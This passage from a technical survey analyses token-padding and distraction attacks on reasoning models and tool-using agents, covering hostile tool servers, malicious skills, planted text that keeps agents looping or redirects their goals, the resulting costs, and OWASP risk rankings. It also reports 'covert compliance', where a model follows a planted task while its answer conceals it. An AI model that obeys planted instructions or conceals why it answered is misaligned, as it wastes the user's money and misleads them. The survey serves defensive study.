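Some of the IFEval losses in small models may occur simply because the distractor task uses up the tokens the model needs to answer. With a programming problem in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 10.2%. Its responses averaged 28,718 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many probably reached the limit before the model gave an answer.

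The experiment lacks a condition with a planted task but no conflicting instruction, which would separate the two effects properly. The decoy attacks come close to such a condition. Kumar and colleagues' decoys didn't conflict with the user's question and hardly lowered accuracy, but a similar decoy sharply lowered the accuracy of the open models that Zhu and colleagues tested on programming tasks. An unrelated problem alone therefore seems to do little harm to short factual answers but more to programs and tool calls.

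### Covert compliance

To study what distracted models' responses reveal about the cause of their answers, the Amazon team also used Claude Sonnet 4 to sort these responses into three patterns. In implicit compliance, the model starts on the planted task without recognising any conflict, and its answer reflects this. In overt compliance, the response openly mentions the planted instruction. In covert compliance, the reasoning follows the planted task, but the final answer reads as if the model had considered only the original prompt.

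Covert compliance made up 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, 54% of Phi-4-mini-reasoning's, 42% of Qwen3-8B's, and 30% of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's. Qwen3-4B had the highest share of overt compliance, at 56% of its distracted responses. Claude had far fewer distracted responses than DeepSeek-R1 on most benchmarks.

A covert answer can still be wrong, but the user can't see why. An answer of "option E" to a four-option question would look odd to anyone who checked it, but a score of nine out of ten looks like any other score. If the provider hides the reasoning, the developer can't see why the answer is wrong either.

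The 75% shows how seldom R1's answers revealed the attack under these conditions, but it isn't evidence that R1 tends to hide things without being told to. In the scoring task, the planted text included instructions not to mention it or explain the scores, so a model that obeyed it fully would not reveal the attack. R1 obeyed almost everything on that benchmark. Short answer formats have a similar effect, because a reply of only two numbers can't also mention the attack.

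The automatic classification is also a weak point. In a related measurement, another model judged whether each response showed signs of distraction. For R1 on IFEval with a programming problem added, it found no such signs in any response, although accuracy had fallen from 88.0% to 8.1%. Either the judge missed the distraction or something else caused the drop. The team acknowledges that measuring distraction requires more robust methods.

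### Training on checkable answers

*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* compares OLMo 2 7B, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This stage of training rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. The paper reports that the training improved accuracy on ordinary prompts but made the model easier to distract, probably because the model also learned to persist with irrelevant tasks.

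The published table shows the opposite. The version with the extra training scores slightly lower on ordinary prompts (30.3% against 32.5% on MATH and 49.3% against 49.6% on MMLU) but higher in all ten comparisons with distractor tasks. The most likely explanation is that the column labels are swapped, since reversing them makes the numbers match the text. The text describes the version with the extra training as especially vulnerable to arithmetic and AIME problems on MMLU, but the two lowest scores in those columns, 0.68% and 0.80%, are labeled as the version without it.

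Even then, the effect is modest. Both versions lost at least 32 points on MMLU with every type of distractor, and the largest gap between them was 12 points. On MATH the gaps ranged from 0.7 to 4.2 points, which could be noise. OLMo 2 7B is also an ordinary chat model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the much longer reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model. Lee and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3-4B, where rewarding only correct answers slightly raised the model's score with random documents in the prompt. Those documents contained no instructions, though, so the training could have made the model better at ignoring irrelevant facts while also making it more likely to follow planted instructions.

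## Tool outputs that prolong or misdirect an agent's work

Padding can do more damage to an agent than to a chatbot, because an agent responds many times during one task. A decoy problem can't push a single response past its maximum length of *M* tokens, but an agent that takes *n* turns can generate up to *nM* tokens. Someone who controls a tool's output can therefore make the agent generate more tokens by lengthening each response or by adding turns.

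### How rereading adds up

Extra turns also increase the input, because the model reads the whole history again each time. Let *B* be the number of tokens in the context at the start, and suppose that each turn adds *d* tokens of tool calls and results. The model reads *B* tokens on the first turn, *B* + *d* on the second, and *B* + (*n* − 1)*d* on the last. The total is

*nB* + *d*(0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *nB* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

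With *B* = 10,000, *d* = 2,000 and *n* = 10, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 90,000. The model reads 190,000 tokens in total, although no single input is longer than 28,000. With only three turns, it would have read 36,000. An attacker who stretches three turns to ten therefore multiplies the number of turns by 3.3 and the total input by 5.3.

Ten turns is a short session for some agents. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, note that research and coding agents routinely make 30 to 50 tool calls or more. At 50 turns, the total in the example would be 2.95 million tokens.

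Prompt caching makes this rereading cheaper. The provider keeps its computations for the start of a prompt and reuses them if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the standard price. In the ten-turn example, the model reads 28,000 new tokens and 162,000 repeated ones. If the cache covers every repeated token, the input costs as much as 28,000 + 16,200 = 44,200 tokens at full price, which is 77% less than without caching. At the January 2026 prices that Lumer and colleagues list for GPT-5.2, the cost falls from about 33 cents to about 8.

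Savings from caching depend on the provider. In tests with a research agent and a 10,000-token system prompt, Lumer and colleagues found that caching cut the total bill by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by at most 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The discount is also easy to lose, because the new prompt no longer matches the stored one if an agent's list of tools changes between requests, as it can with MCP servers.

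Caching doesn't lower the price of output, so the victim of an attack that makes the model write more pays the full rate for the extra text. In January 2026, GPT-5.2's output cost 80 times as much per token as its cached input.

### A tool server that withholds its result

Zhou and colleagues' attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* lengthens the model's responses and adds turns. The attacker's tool server presents a series of needless steps as part of the tool's normal procedure. At each step, the model has to include a long, meaningless text in its tool call, and if it shortens the text, the server requests it again. After the last step, the server returns the true result. The tool keeps its name and function, and the attacker changes only the descriptions and messages that the model reads. An automated search refines these to find wording that produces long runs but still leads to a correct answer.

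The extra tokens are in the tool calls, so the attack doesn't depend on long reasoning and also works on models that weren't trained for it, such as Llama-3.3-70B.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 261 queries from the ToolBench collection and 203 from the BFCL collection, all of which called for a single tool. The table gives the average number of output tokens per query, without and with the attack. The success columns compare the share of tasks solved without the attack to the share in which the attack worked and the model still solved the task.

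| Model | ToolBench: output tokens | Factor | Success | BFCL: output tokens | Factor | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 | 315 | 98% → 96% | 195 → 77,052 | 395 | 100% → 94% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 | 102 | 95% → 81% | 770 → 67,585 | 88 | 99% → 83% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 | 100 | 95% → 83% | 389 → 67,656 | 174 | 89% → 83% |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 483 | 91% → 81% | 87 → 57,255 | 658 | 84% → 78% |
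| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 | 333 | 87% → 79% | 157 → 68,464 | 436 | 95% → 76% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66 | 90% → 84% | 950 → 90,298 | 95 | 98% → 92% |

The experiment capped each response at 16,384 tokens, and every average total under attack is more than three times that, so no attack on a single response could have produced these totals.

The factors range from 65.51 to 658.10, mostly because the baselines differ, as with decoys. Mistral Large has the highest factor, on BFCL, but the lowest token count under attack in the table.

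The paper describes the 658-fold increase as one in cost per query, but it counts only output. It leaves out the prompt, which the model reads even in a normal run, and the rereading that the attack causes. If a model spreads 60,000 output tokens over six tool calls and then answers, each call adds about 10,000 tokens to the history. With *d* = 10,000 and *n* = 7, the second term of the formula puts the rereading at 210,000 input tokens. The model therefore reads several times as much extra text as it writes, though at a much lower price per token.

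Zhou and colleagues describe task success as close to normal, but the figure under attack is about nine percentage points lower on average, with gaps ranging from 2 to 19 points. Some of that gap may be harmless to the user, because a run in which the model solved the task but skipped the needless steps also counts as a failure of the attack. The figures under attack are therefore a lower limit on how often users got a correct answer.

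For comparison, the researchers tried decoys in the style of OverThink. On ToolBench, Qwen-3-32B used 8,743 tokens with a decoy and GLM-4.5-Air used 12,580, but Llama-3.3-70B used only 389. Repeating the decoy over six tool calls raised Qwen's average to 14,389 and slightly lowered GLM's. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the decoys, because these tasks involve no retrieved documents and the researchers put the decoy in the user's question instead. A decoy meant to prolong reasoning can also do little to a model that doesn't reason at length.

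A hand-written version of the server, made without the automated search, led to between half and nine-tenths as many tokens as the refined version. The search mainly made the attack more reliable. With Qwen-3-32B on ToolBench, it raised the share of runs in which the attack worked and the answer was correct from 51% to 81%.

Zhou and colleagues ran these experiments in a simulator they built by modifying an open agent framework. The tools returned placeholder data, and each task involved one tool and one user request. The researchers acknowledge that results may differ in real agent software and on longer tasks with several tools.

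### The same idea in a working agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues tested a similar design in a real installation of OpenClaw. A malicious skill tells the agent that the data provider requires a verification procedure, and a small program bundled with the skill checks each step. As in the simulator, the agent has to supply long, useless text several times before it gets the correct result. An attacker could publish such a skill openly or tamper with a package that an honest skill depends on. Dong and colleagues also suggest that planted text could lead the agent to write and install such a skill itself.

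The attack was tested at three strengths on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The light version has two short steps and the heavy version five long ones. The table gives the median number of input tokens over all turns, with the ratio to a normal request in brackets.

| Model | Normal request | Light | Medium | Heavy | Output tokens, normal → heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
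| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 (4.30) | 91,556 (6.86) | 218,697 (16.40) | 267 → 1,273 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 149,523 (2.77) | 147,991 (2.74) | 154,844 (2.87) | 719 → 3,667 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 256,792 (4.24) | 229,354 (3.79) | 310,394 (5.12) | 343 → 5,333 |

The models returned the expected result in every setting except one, Claude under the heavy attack.

Under the heavy attack, Gemini read about 205,000 more input tokens than usual and wrote about 1,000 more output tokens. About 91% of the input came from the cache, which is billed at a lower rate. Dong and colleagues price all input at the full rate, which gives 29 cents for the heavy run and 2 cents for a normal request. If cached input were priced at the rate Lumer and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the costs would be about 6 cents and 0.6 cents, and the attack would multiply the victim's cost by 11 instead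 of 15.

Gemini's factor of 16.40 also depends on the baseline. Dong and colleagues compare the attack with typical requests to the agent, and say that the ratios don't isolate the extra work on one identical task. When they compared one heavy run with a matched run without the attack, Gemini's factor was 8.89. The attacked run took nine more model calls, six more tool calls and 56 more seconds.

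Whether the user notices depends on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call, including the long useless text. A terminal that shows only progress updates can display brief messages in place of the calls, and the skill includes instructions for the agent to write such messages. A scheduled run may show nothing until someone reads the logs or the bill. The researchers disabled scheduled runs to limit their costs, so they did not measure what happens when an agent triggers the skill repeatedly by itself.

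### Why one attack gives 658 and the other 16

The gap is partly due to the simulator's factors being for output and the OpenClaw factors being for input. But a gap remains when output is measured in both cases. The OpenClaw attack raised output by factors of 2 to 16, to at most 5,333 tokens, while the smallest average output under attack in the simulator was 57,255 tokens.

The baselines differ even more. An OpenClaw agent reads its system prompt, tool descriptions and installed skills before it does anything, so a normal request takes between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. To multiply Claude's normal input by 658, an attacker would have to make it read about 40 million tokens. A high baseline also makes a large increase look small when it is expressed as a multiple. The heavy attack added about 250,000 input tokens for Claude and 205,000 for Gemini, although Claude's multiple was less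 than a third of Gemini's.

The agents in OpenClaw could also avoid most of the writing. They could run shell commands, and a short script can produce the useless text instantly. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote such a script early on, and its input stayed near 150,000 tokens at all three strengths. Gemini wrote parts of the text itself before it switched to a script. Some of the coding agents that Kumar and colleagues tested did much the same with decoy problems. Even with a script, the agent still has to call the tool, read the reply and reread its history at each step, which is why DeepSeek's input remained almost three times the normal level.

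Dong and colleagues tried to defeat scripting by changing one detail of the required text at every step. In the recorded runs, this version used more input than the plain one, but DeepSeek read the new detail from each reply and updated its script. The change therefore added some coordination work without bringing back the long outputs.

Claude's failure shows another way for an agent to run up costs. Under the heavy attack, it went through so much trial and error that its history no longer fit in the context window, and OpenClaw compacted the history into a shorter version. Because the run displayed a recovery warning and did not return the expected result, an attacker who wants to stay hidden would count it as a failure. It still used more tokens and cost the account holder more than any other run in the table, about a dollar at full price.

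It is unclear how much each of these causes contributes, because nobody has run the same attack on the same models in both settings. The two studies share no models, and Zhou and colleagues refined their wording with an automated search. The OpenClaw results are the better guide for an agent that can run code. The simulator's results may be closer for an agent that has a few fixed tools and cannot write scripts.

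### Agents that don't know when to stop

A hostile tool can count the agent's steps and control when it returns its result. A web page or document can't do this, but it can influence when the agent stops. Most agents stop when the model judges the task complete, and the model bases that judgement on everything in its context, including text from untrusted sources.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, planted text that makes finished work look unfinished. They wrote ten kinds of this text, including false progress reports, appeals to authority and requirements that depend on each other in a circle. They tested it on eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that call for tools such as web browsing. They ran each model 3,000 times.

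Fixed texts made the agents take an average of 2.33 times as many steps as usual. Xu and colleagues then built a system that first probes an agent's habits, such as how readily it defers to authority or how thoroughly it checks its work, and then writes text tailored to those habits. With this system, agents averaged 3.57 times as many steps and 3.93 times as many tokens as usual. The largest increase was 25-fold. Xu and colleagues write of unbounded execution, but the 3.57 average reflects runs that took longer and then ended.

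Open-ended tasks were more vulnerable than tasks with a checkable answer, such as maths problems. This makes sense if the attack works by casting doubt on whether the work is done. A model can check its answer to a maths problem, but it could nearly always continue a literature search a little longer.

The tools in these tests were also simulated, by a program that generated realistic results to fit each task. The researchers measured steps because they were studying behaviour, not the accuracy of the answers. With real pages, more surrounding material might make the planted text less noticeable, or the task might end sooner for unrelated reasons.

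Agents can also get stuck in loops without any hostile text. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches agent code for loops with no effective limit. It flagged 74 loops in 6,549 projects, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one example, the code keeps calling the model as long as its responses contain web search requests, and adds each exchange to the history. The loop normally ends when a response contains no such request, but the code has no limit that would force it to end.

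Those 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the real share may be higher because the program looks only for problems visible in the code and may miss some of those. Common agent frameworks let developers limit the number of turns, but Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave the limit out or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. In such a project, a document or web page written by a stranger might be enough to keep the loop going, with no fixed limit on the cost.

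Contradictory tool descriptions can cause a similar loop. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an agent that writes programs to use its tools. One tool's description calls for a follow-up step that undoes what the tool just did. The agent follows the description, its program fails, and it writes a new one that fails in the same way, so it never completes the user's query. An agent that calls tools one at a time would run into the same contradiction, but a person would have more chances to intervene between attempts.

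### Sending an agent after the wrong task

A tool result can also misdirect an agent by giving it an irrelevant but plausible subtask. There is little evidence for this. A good test would put a harmless subtask in a tool result and record whether the agent still did its own task and how many tokens it spent on the subtask. Kumar and colleagues came close to this test when they hid decoys in files that coding agents read, but they designed them to leave the user's software working. Other studies used blunt commands, put the distraction in the prompt, or gave the attacker a harmful goal.

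*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2024) tested two kinds of attack. One told the agent to repeat its last action many times, and the other told it to take a harmless action unrelated to its task. In a simulator with 144 test cases, the command to repeat raised the failure rate of an agent running on GPT-3.5-Turbo from 15.3% to 59.4%, and the irrelevant action raised it to 26.4%. The command to repeat also raised the failure rate from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude-2.

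In those tests, the planted command was part of the user's own instruction. The researchers also built two working agents, one for email and one for data files, and compared commands planted in the user's instruction with commands planted in the material the agent had to read.

| Attack | Email agent: in the instruction | Email agent: in an email | Data agent: in the instruction | Data agent: in the file |
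|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | 90% | 20% | 85% | 0% |
| Do something irrelevant | 75% | 60% | 90% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded. Both attacks succeeded less often when they arrived in outside material, but the drop was much smaller for the irrelevant action than for the command to repeat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an email agent is more sensitive to commands in a message because its job is to understand messages and act on them. The data agent ignored planted commands even when a file contained nothing else. But when the attacker controlled the data agent directly and it passed its output to the email agent, both attacks succeeded in 75% to 80% of cases.

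The effect did not last. When the researchers left the exchange from a successful attack in the agent's memory and gave it ten new instructions, it carried out all of them normally. These results are useful mainly for comparing the routes an attack can take, since the models are long out of date and the planted text openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

The study of distractor injection used more recent models and planted real subtasks, such as programming problems. It tested function calling with BFCL V3, which requires a model to choose the right tools and arguments over several turns. On this test, the planted task harmed the performance of DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller models far more than the conflicting instruction alone did.

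| Model | Accuracy: no attack | Instruction only | With programming problem | Tokens: no attack → with problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.4% | 56.6% | 40.2% | 391 → 2,131 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 402 → 2,191 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.9% | 33.8% | 20.2% | 347 → 3,837 |

The instruction alone changed accuracy by less than one point. The programming problem lowered it by 13 to 19 points and multiplied the token count by 5 to 11. With the same kind of problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than two points, and its average token count rose only from 322 to 372. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* notes that function calling was the least affected of the five benchmarks, and suggests that the structured system prompts used for tools are harder to override. But the distractors were in the user's prompt, which a model has more reason to obey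 than a tool result. A model that has learned to treat tool results as data might be less affected by a distractor in a tool result than it was in these tests.

Tests with websites put the distraction on pages that an agent would visit during a task. In a preliminary experiment for *WebTrap* (2026), a browser agent comes across a page with instructions to take a detour and then return. The experiment checks whether the agent follows the detour and then resumes the user's task. This is close to harmless misdirection, but the attacks that build on it have harmful goals, such as leaking a file. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also focuses on harmful goals. It uses 18 everyday tasks, such as checking a calendar or ordering food, on copies of six websites. The sites contain planted text meant to persuade the agent to click through to a pornographic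 site.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks work. In one test, called objective drifting, planted text gradually replaces the agent's goal. For example, a shopping agent that should look for low prices reads product descriptions that keep stressing the brand. In task injection, the planted text adds a second task and links it to the first through steps that look natural. If the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants the agent to send an email, the text first gives the agent a reason to search the inbox. The table compares this with a single message that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first.

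| Model | Goal gradually replaced | Second task, single message | Second task, linked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92% | 82% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 63% | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74% | 2% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 almost always rejected the single message, but it drifted from its original goal in about three-quarters of the tests. A model that recognises a foreign command may still miss a slow change in its task. The linked steps also worked better than the single message on most models, which suggests that a plausible connection to the user's task helps. It may also have helped that the attacker in that test could see what the agent did and adjust the text over several turns. Someone who writes an ordinary web page usually can't do that.

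The attackers' tasks were also harmful, and Jiang and colleagues had checked that GPT-5.1 would refuse them if it recognised them. Models might accept a harmless detour more often, because their safety training gives them less reason to refuse it. The study measured how often attacks succeeded and how many turns they took, so it does not show how many tokens a detour would add.

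## How extra tokens become lost availability

Extra tokens delay the user's answer, add to the bill of whoever pays for them, and leave the machine generating them with less time and memory for everyone else's requests. A system is available when it answers its legitimate users in time and at a bearable cost, so high bills can make it unavailable, as can congestion.

### What a request costs

Liu and colleagues approximate the provider's cost for one request as

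*C* ≈ *κ*(*I* + *R* + *A*)

where *I*, *R* and *A* are the numbers of input, reasoning and answer tokens, and *κ* is the average cost of processing one token, including hardware time and energy. A request with 500 input tokens, 500 reasoning tokens and 200 answer tokens costs 1,200*κ*. If a decoy adds 300 input tokens and 7,000 reasoning tokens, the cost rises to 8,500*κ*. That is about 7 times as much, although the reasoning alone grew 15-fold.

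The formula treats all tokens alike, but a model processes its input in parallel and generates its output one token at a time, so an output token usually takes much more machine time. Each new token also takes longer to generate as the context grows, because the model has to attend to all the earlier tokens. A more detailed version of the formula therefore includes a term that grows with the square of the output length. The linear version underestimates the machine time needed for the very long responses an attacker wants.

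Long responses also take up memory. For every token in the context, the server stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. This store, called the key-value cache, is held in the memory of the accelerators, the chips that run the model, and the server normally needs it until the response is finished.

Suppose a request starts with *I* input tokens and generates *G* more at a steady *v* tokens per second. It lasts *G*/*v* seconds and keeps an average of *I* + *G*/2 tokens in memory, so its total use of memory over time is

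(*G*/*v*) × (*I* + *G*/2)

If the input is short, a request's total memory use (memory multiplied by time) grows roughly with *G*². A response 16 times as long as normal holds about 16 times as much memory for 16 times as long, so its total is about 256 times as high. When memory runs short, the server can run fewer requests at once, and the others have to wait.

### The attacker's share of computing time

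Suppose a fraction *p* of all requests are hostile and each takes *k* times as much computing time as a normal one. For every normal request's worth of time, the hostile requests use *pk* and the normal ones use 1 − *p*. The attacker's share is therefore

*s* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

The attacker gets half of the computing time when *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 16, this takes only 5.9% of requests.

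Liu and colleagues measured this share in a simulation of a small service. The server ran one copy of a model across eight A100 accelerators and processed one request at a time. The normal traffic was 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They replaced up to ten of these with ReasoningBomb prompts and ran the test under each of four token caps.

The table shows the results with 10% hostile requests. The values of *k* come from solving the formula above for *k*.

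| Token cap | Attacker's share of computing time | Implied *k* | Normal requests per minute, without and with attack | Drop in normal requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 9.65, 6.90 | 28.5% |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 8.69, 5.73 | 34.1% |
| 16,384 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 7.89, 4.36 | 44.7% |
| 32,768 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 8.52, 4.28 | 49.8% |

A *k* of 16 is consistent with ReasoningBomb prompts producing 16 times as many output tokens as SimpleQA questions. The paper's lower ratio of 6 to 7 comes from an average that includes harder trick questions, which the simulation didn't use. The match is this close partly by luck, since the simulation ran only one model and computing time isn't strictly proportional to tokens.

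The attacker's share of computing time depends heavily on what other users ask, and the 64.3% figure describes a service that mostly answers trivia. If normal traffic were split evenly between SimpleQA and the trick questions, *k* would be about 6.9, and hostile requests making up 10% of the total would take 43% of the computing time. If normal traffic were all competition maths questions, *k* would be 1.6 and the share 15%.

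Hostile requests took 64.3% of the time, so normal throughput should have fallen by the same percentage, but it fell by only 49.8%. Based on the reported rates, the 100 normal requests took an average of 7.0 seconds each without the attack. With it, the 90 that remained took about 5.0 seconds each, and the ten hostile ones about 81 seconds each. The ten questions that the researchers removed were probably slower than average, so removing them made the drop in throughput look smaller. With the lowest cap, which cuts slow responses short, the drop nearly matches the hostile requests' share of the time.

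Some of the difference may also be chance. Without an attack, the server handled more requests per minute with a 32,768-token cap than with a 16,384-token cap, even though raising the cap can't shorten responses. The results for small amounts of hostile traffic are even less certain, because 1% of the requests was a single prompt. At the highest cap, that prompt took 20.7% of the computing time, while the formula gives 14% with a *k* of 16.

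To make up 10% of all requests, an attacker must send about 11 hostile prompts for every 100 normal ones, which is easy against an internal company tool and much harder against a service with millions of users.

### Waiting behind a long request

Throughput doesn't show how long people wait. Suppose a server handles one request at a time, each takes 5 seconds, and six arrive per minute at random moments. The server is busy half the time. The average wait before a request starts is given by the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory:

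*W* = *λE*[*S*²] / (2(1 − *ρ*))

Here *λ* is the number of arrivals per second, *S* is the time a request takes, and *ρ* is the fraction of time the server is busy. The result is 2.5 seconds.

If one request in 100 takes 80 seconds, about as long as a hostile prompt took in the simulation, the server is busy 57.5% of the time instead of 50%, but the average wait rises to about 10.4 seconds. The formula squares the processing times, so a few very long requests increase the wait out of proportion to the work they add. If one request in ten takes 80 seconds, 75 seconds of work arrive every minute, and the queue keeps growing until the attack stops.

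Most commercial servers process many requests at once, so one long response rarely blocks all the others, but it still uses memory and computing time that they need. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect on a server with eight H200 accelerators that handled 25 queries at a time. The agents used the hostile tool server that withholds its result.

The attack raised peak use of the key-value cache from typically under 1% to between 35% and 74%. Peak use was highest for Mistral Large on the ToolBench queries, where it rose from 0.4% to 73.9%. If all 25 queries were under attack at the peak, each used about 3% of the cache. At that rate, a few dozen attacked agents could fill the server's cache, though one would have little effect.

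Energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, it rose 561-fold, from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours, while output tokens rose 315-fold. For Mistral Large on the BFCL queries, energy use rose 535-fold and output tokens 658-fold. Token counts therefore give only a rough idea of energy use.

The researchers also ran an ordinary workload on the same server while the agents worked through the ToolBench queries. The table gives that workload's generation speed in tokens per second.

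| Agent's model | Normal tool server | Decoy in the style of OverThink | Hostile tool server | Drop with hostile server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3,594 | 3,728 | 1,672 | 53% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 4,602 | 4,550 | 1,793 | 61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 3,753 | 3,189 | 2,324 | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 2,898 | 2,724 | 1,716 | 41% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 3,812 | 3,711 | 2,106 | 45% |
| Seed-32B | 4,001 | 4,058 | 1,417 | 65% |

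The other workload lost about half its speed on average, both here and on BFCL. Zhou and colleagues call the effect of the decoys negligible, which is mostly right, though the decoys cut the workload's speed by 15% with GLM-4.5-Air here and by 20% with Mistral Large on BFCL. The researchers attribute the difference between the two attacks to the many turns the hostile server causes. But the decoys also produced far fewer tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more text.

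Both studies report that other work slowed by about half, but they measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted how many requests were completed when one in ten was hostile. Zhou and colleagues measured how fast other work ran alongside a steady stream of attacked tasks. Neither result predicts what would happen at a large provider, which can spread the load over many machines.

### Who bears the loss

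A deployment can suffer several kinds of loss from the same padding, and the way a service charges determines who bears most of them.

| Loss | With a flat subscription | With metered use |
|---|---|---|
| A larger bill | The provider, which can't pass on the extra cost | The account holder |
| A missed deadline | The user | The user, while the account holder pays for the late answer |
| An exhausted quota | The subscriber, who has to wait for it to reset | The account holder, whose other requests the provider refuses |
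| A paid request with no answer | The provider pays for the computing, and the user gets nothing | The account holder pays and gets nothing |
| A stalled workflow | Everyone who depends on the result | The same people, while the account holder also pays for any retries |

Many application operators buy tokens at metered prices but charge their users a fixed fee or nothing. The supplier then earns money on the extra tokens, unless congestion slows its other customers.

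A provider that charges a flat subscription has a stronger reason to care about wasted tokens. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that users' polite phrases had cost the company "tens of millions of dollars". No attacker was involved, but small additions to many requests can still be expensive.

An exhausted quota can make a service unavailable to one customer even when the provider has plenty of capacity, and the provider may not notice. Suppose an account is limited to a million output tokens a day and a normal task takes 1,000. Twelve attacked tasks of 80,000 tokens each would use 960,000, leaving room for only 40 normal tasks instead of 1,000.

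Delays can also add to the bill. A person might wait for the 93-second response in Kumar and colleagues' ChatGPT trial, but a program with a 60-second limit would time out and might retry. If it retries three times and the server finishes every abandoned response, the account holder pays for four long responses and receives none. Any later step that needs the answer must wait or fail, and the retries add to the load on the server.

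### The price of one attacked task

The most expensive losses come from agents. In Zhou and colleagues' ToolBench test, tasks with Llama-3.3-70B averaged 81,830 output tokens under attack. The table shows what that many tokens would cost at the January 2026 rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Lumer and colleagues listed. The estimate assumes that the agent spreads the output evenly over six tool calls and then answers, that the cache covers all repeated text, and that the initial prompt is short enough to ignore.

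| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 81,830 | $14.00 | 114.6 cents |
| Input read for the first time | 81,830 | $1.75 | 14.3 cents |
| Repeated input from the cache | 204,570 | $0.175 | 3.6 cents |
| Total | | | 132.5 cents |

The 260 output tokens of a normal task would cost about 0.4 cents. Without caching, the attacked task would cost about $1.65. Prices vary by model, but each dollar charged per million output tokens adds about 8 cents to the cost of an attacked task like this one.

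At 1,000 attacked tasks a day, a loss of $1.32 per task comes to nearly $40,000 a month. A decoy on a web page that adds 5,000 reasoning tokens does much less financial damage. At the same rates, it costs 7 cents per request, or about $2,100 a month for 1,000 requests a day.

### OWASP's ranking and real incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) put "unbounded consumption" tenth in its 2025 list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes applications that let users run a model excessively and without control, which can lead to outages, financial losses and theft of the model. One example is "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of a service that pays per use.

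The category is much broader than adversarial padding. Three of its seven examples concern copying a model or extracting its internals, and others concern floods of requests or oversized inputs. The closest example is an unusually demanding query submitted by the attacker, whereas an innocent user submits the query when the padding is in a web page.

The category rose to sixth place in the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The security company Invicti says the new entry focuses on cost asymmetry and how reasoning models drain resources, which brings the category closer to padding attacks.

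The higher rank doesn't show that such attacks have become more common, because OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents and the order reflects both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributed the rise of unbounded consumption to the resources and costs needed to tackle it. Misinformation ranks one place lower, although OWASP counts it among the top threats by number of incidents.

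OWASP's 2025 entry cites a report on one real attack, a security incident at the software company Sourcegraph. The report's title mentions manipulated API limits and a denial-of-service attack, so this was tampering with usage limits rather than planting text to prolong a model's reasoning.

Systems can also run out of capacity without an attacker. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe how heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computing needed for its reasoning disrupted service when DeepSeek-R1 launched. Their source is a post on a website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, so the details are uncertain. They also warn that agents with computer access may start background processes that have no clear end and keep using the server.

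A sudden rise in a bill or in queue length is therefore weak evidence of an attack. To confirm padding, an investigator would need to find the planted text and show that requests containing it used more tokens than similar requests without it. An account holder can make that comparison even if the provider hides the reasoning, as long as the logs include the retrieved text and the token count for each request.

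## Detecting and removing padding

A service can look for padding before the model reads it, while the model is reasoning, or after an agent has run for several turns. Later checks have more evidence, but the model has used more tokens by then.

### Safety and injection detectors

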